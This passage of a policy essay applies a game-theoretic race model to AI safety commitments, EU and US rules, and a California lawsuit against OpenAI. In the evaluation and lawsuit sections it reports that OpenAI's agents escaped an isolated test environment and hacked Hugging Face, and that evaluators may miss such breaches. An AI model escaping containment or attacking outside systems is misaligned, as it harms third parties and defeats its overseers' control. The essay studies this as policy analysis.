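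thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint. OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance. If the critics are right, a public promise shrank within about nine weeks, and the only cost to OpenAI was bad press. OpenAI may still widen the access in later phases.

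OpenAI also presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. It sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. One signatory, Nvidia, mainly sells chips to the competing AI developers. Chinese developers are not party to the accord.

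President Trump described the race to reporters in the model's terms. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Even if he is wrong, companies that believe this will feel the same pressure to cut corners as if it were true. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the day's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

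Better access would not solve everything, because evaluators often can't tell how a model will behave outside the test, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research pointed out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The outside researchers who investigated spent six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated much worse than their own. A breach could easily go unnoticed under those conditions.

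### Laws and a lawsuit

GovAI writes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Unlike a voluntary framework, which a company can ignore, the EU's rules apply to everyone who sells there. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the code of practice that accompanies the rules on general-purpose AI, but it still has to obey the Act.

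For breaches of those rules, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the short two-developer race, a certain fine that takes a share *f* of an UNSAFE developer's earnings puts the selection threshold at

1 − 1/(3*s*(1 − *f*)).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, a fine of 3% lowers the threshold from 0.778 to 0.771, which is almost no change. (The comparison is rough, since a company's turnover can be much larger than its profit and the Commission could fine it more than once.)

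The Commission can also order a company to withdraw an AI model from the EU market. If that market were worth a quarter of the prize, losing it would lower the threshold to 0.70, or to 0.56 if a careful rival then won that quarter. This power therefore matters more than the fine in the race model, if the Commission is willing to use it against a product millions of Europeans already rely on.

In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, until late 2027 and 2028. Under the model, the delay would relieve over-regulation if developers were collectively better off skipping those precautions. But when a hiring system fails, much of the harm falls on the applicants, and the developers' payoffs don't include that harm.

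In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, while an earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a project takes twelve months and the access period delays it by its full length, a developer that refused access would be about 1.08 times as fast under the final order and 1.25 times as fast under the draft. Counting only developers' gains, the month is worthwhile if it averts a risk of more than about 8%, while the 90 days would have to avert a risk of more than 20%. The shorter check is easier to justify, but it may miss more problems.

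Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory from 2028. Anthropic supported it along with the California and New York laws, but Amodei no longer considers such transparency laws enough. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for binding rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block models it found too dangerous, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft.

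The model predicts this from a developer in the dilemma zone, who would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals. One would also expect it from a large company that wanted to hinder small ones, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The proposal doesn't show which explanation is right. An audit that starts in 2028 will come too late if somebody wins the race before then.

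California is trying to impose a cost through the courts. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from these practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

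The case combines two kinds of sanction that are separate in the model. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a penalty for that would fall only on companies that made promises and broke them. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which would be unlawful regardless of what it had promised. If the first argument succeeds, companies will have reason to keep their pledges or stop making them.

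### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made a set of safety promises to the White House, recorded in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) drew up a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

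OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that took good precautions but didn't disclose them would score badly. This is a particular problem for security, where a company may have good reason not to publish details. But a rival deciding whether to trust a promise can't see undisclosed precautions either. The scores suggest that real companies have much less information for judging each other's promises than the signers in the model do.

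Anthropic has also reviewed its own compliance with its policy, and in October 2024 it listed several ways in which it had fallen short. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic probably takes its policy fairly seriously, since it reported even a three-day delay. But it judged its own breaches and then relaxed the rule, which no party to a binding agreement could do alone.

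### Evidence that competition is eroding safety

Showing a safety dilemma requires evidence that companies skip precautions because of their rivals, and that they would be better off if they all took them. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Anthropic changed a central promise and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. It had an interest in blaming others, but also in not admitting that competition could influence its decisions.

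A release by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2025 shows how the pressure can spread. DeepSeek published a powerful model whose weights anyone could download, and its documentation didn't mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them, and that the model was probably not dangerous. But it argues that the release strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models would exist anyway. Transformer reported the same week that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. This shows how closely the companies watch each other, but not that OpenAI skipped any precautions.

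Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed before safety. He counts it as one of 80 known incidents, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. No court has tested these allegations. Accidents can also have other causes. Amodei attributes similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic partly to faulty training environments that its filters missed. A company can make such a mistake without deciding to take a risk, although racing may leave it less time to find the fault.

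The best argument against a dilemma is that competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In the model's terms, hiring better researchers would help a careful developer recover some of the speed it loses.

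The evidence for this comes mostly from Amodei himself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race for capability by competing at the frontier, which is a poor trade if even its own safety standards are too low. Both effects could be real. Companies might copy practices that are easy to adopt and attract recruits, yet still avoid long delays. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. It promises a significant effort to match a rival's better precaution where this is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

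The second part of the diagnosis, that all the companies would gain from stopping, has much less support. Amodei and Altman both say they want to pace progress, which suggests that they expect to gain something from doing so together. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed the idea but said research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

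### Evidence that regulation is holding AI back

Direct measurements for AI are scarce, partly because the strictest rules are new. Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led to the removal of about a third of available apps and the number of new apps then fell by half.

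This large effect shows that a rule can prevent products from ever appearing. It isn't evidence of over-regulation in the model's sense, because the study didn't weigh the lost apps against the privacy that people gained. Privacy rules for many small apps are also very different from safety tests for a few expensive AI models. A company that spends billions on a model can absorb a compliance cost that would deter a solo app developer.

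To spare small companies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main burdens on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Start-ups dispute that this protects them, and Lawfare argues that policymakers should look at what companies actually experience rather than at exemptions on paper. That seems right, and it is a reason to measure the costs, but Lawfare's argument doesn't include a measurement.

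The strongest argument against delay is that patients would wait longer for cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Delaying a cure by a year could harm the public far more than the company selling it, but the model includes only the company's loss. Amodei makes this argument at the start of an essay that calls for slower progress, so he evidently thinks the risks now outweigh the harm of delay.

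### Where the model does not fit

Some of the available numbers could be mistaken for the model's disaster probability, which is one developer's chance of losing its gains. Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's safety leaders put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, but that is a judgement about the whole technology. The 80 incidents Bonta counted harmed or endangered outsiders, but none of them wiped out OpenAI's earnings. The Hugging Face attack would hardly count as a disaster in the model if judged only by its effect on OpenAI.

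Real precautions also leave some risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build and test their systems. This view is partly consistent with the model, but in the model SAFE developers remove the danger completely, and nobody knows how to do that for the most advanced AI.

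Suppose precautions only halved the risk. With a speed advantage of 1.5, all-SAFE would pay developers more when

1 − *p_r*/2 > 1.5(1 − *p_r*),

which means a risk above 0.5 instead of 0.33. The selection threshold would rise from 0.78 to 0.88. At a risk of 0.4, weak precautions would therefore turn a safety dilemma into a race where developers did better without them. A regulator could respond by dropping the precautions or by finding better ones, and the model offers no help with that choice.

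AI companies also race repeatedly. They release new models every few months, and a company that comes second with one model can come first with the next. The earlier formulas may still apply if each release is a separate short race, but the results for long races fit better if the releases are rounds in a longer contest. Trump's remark about a winner and a loser implies a single decisive prize. The companies' published policies don't show which kind of race they are in, and one company could reasonably see a series of product launches where another sees its only chance to win.
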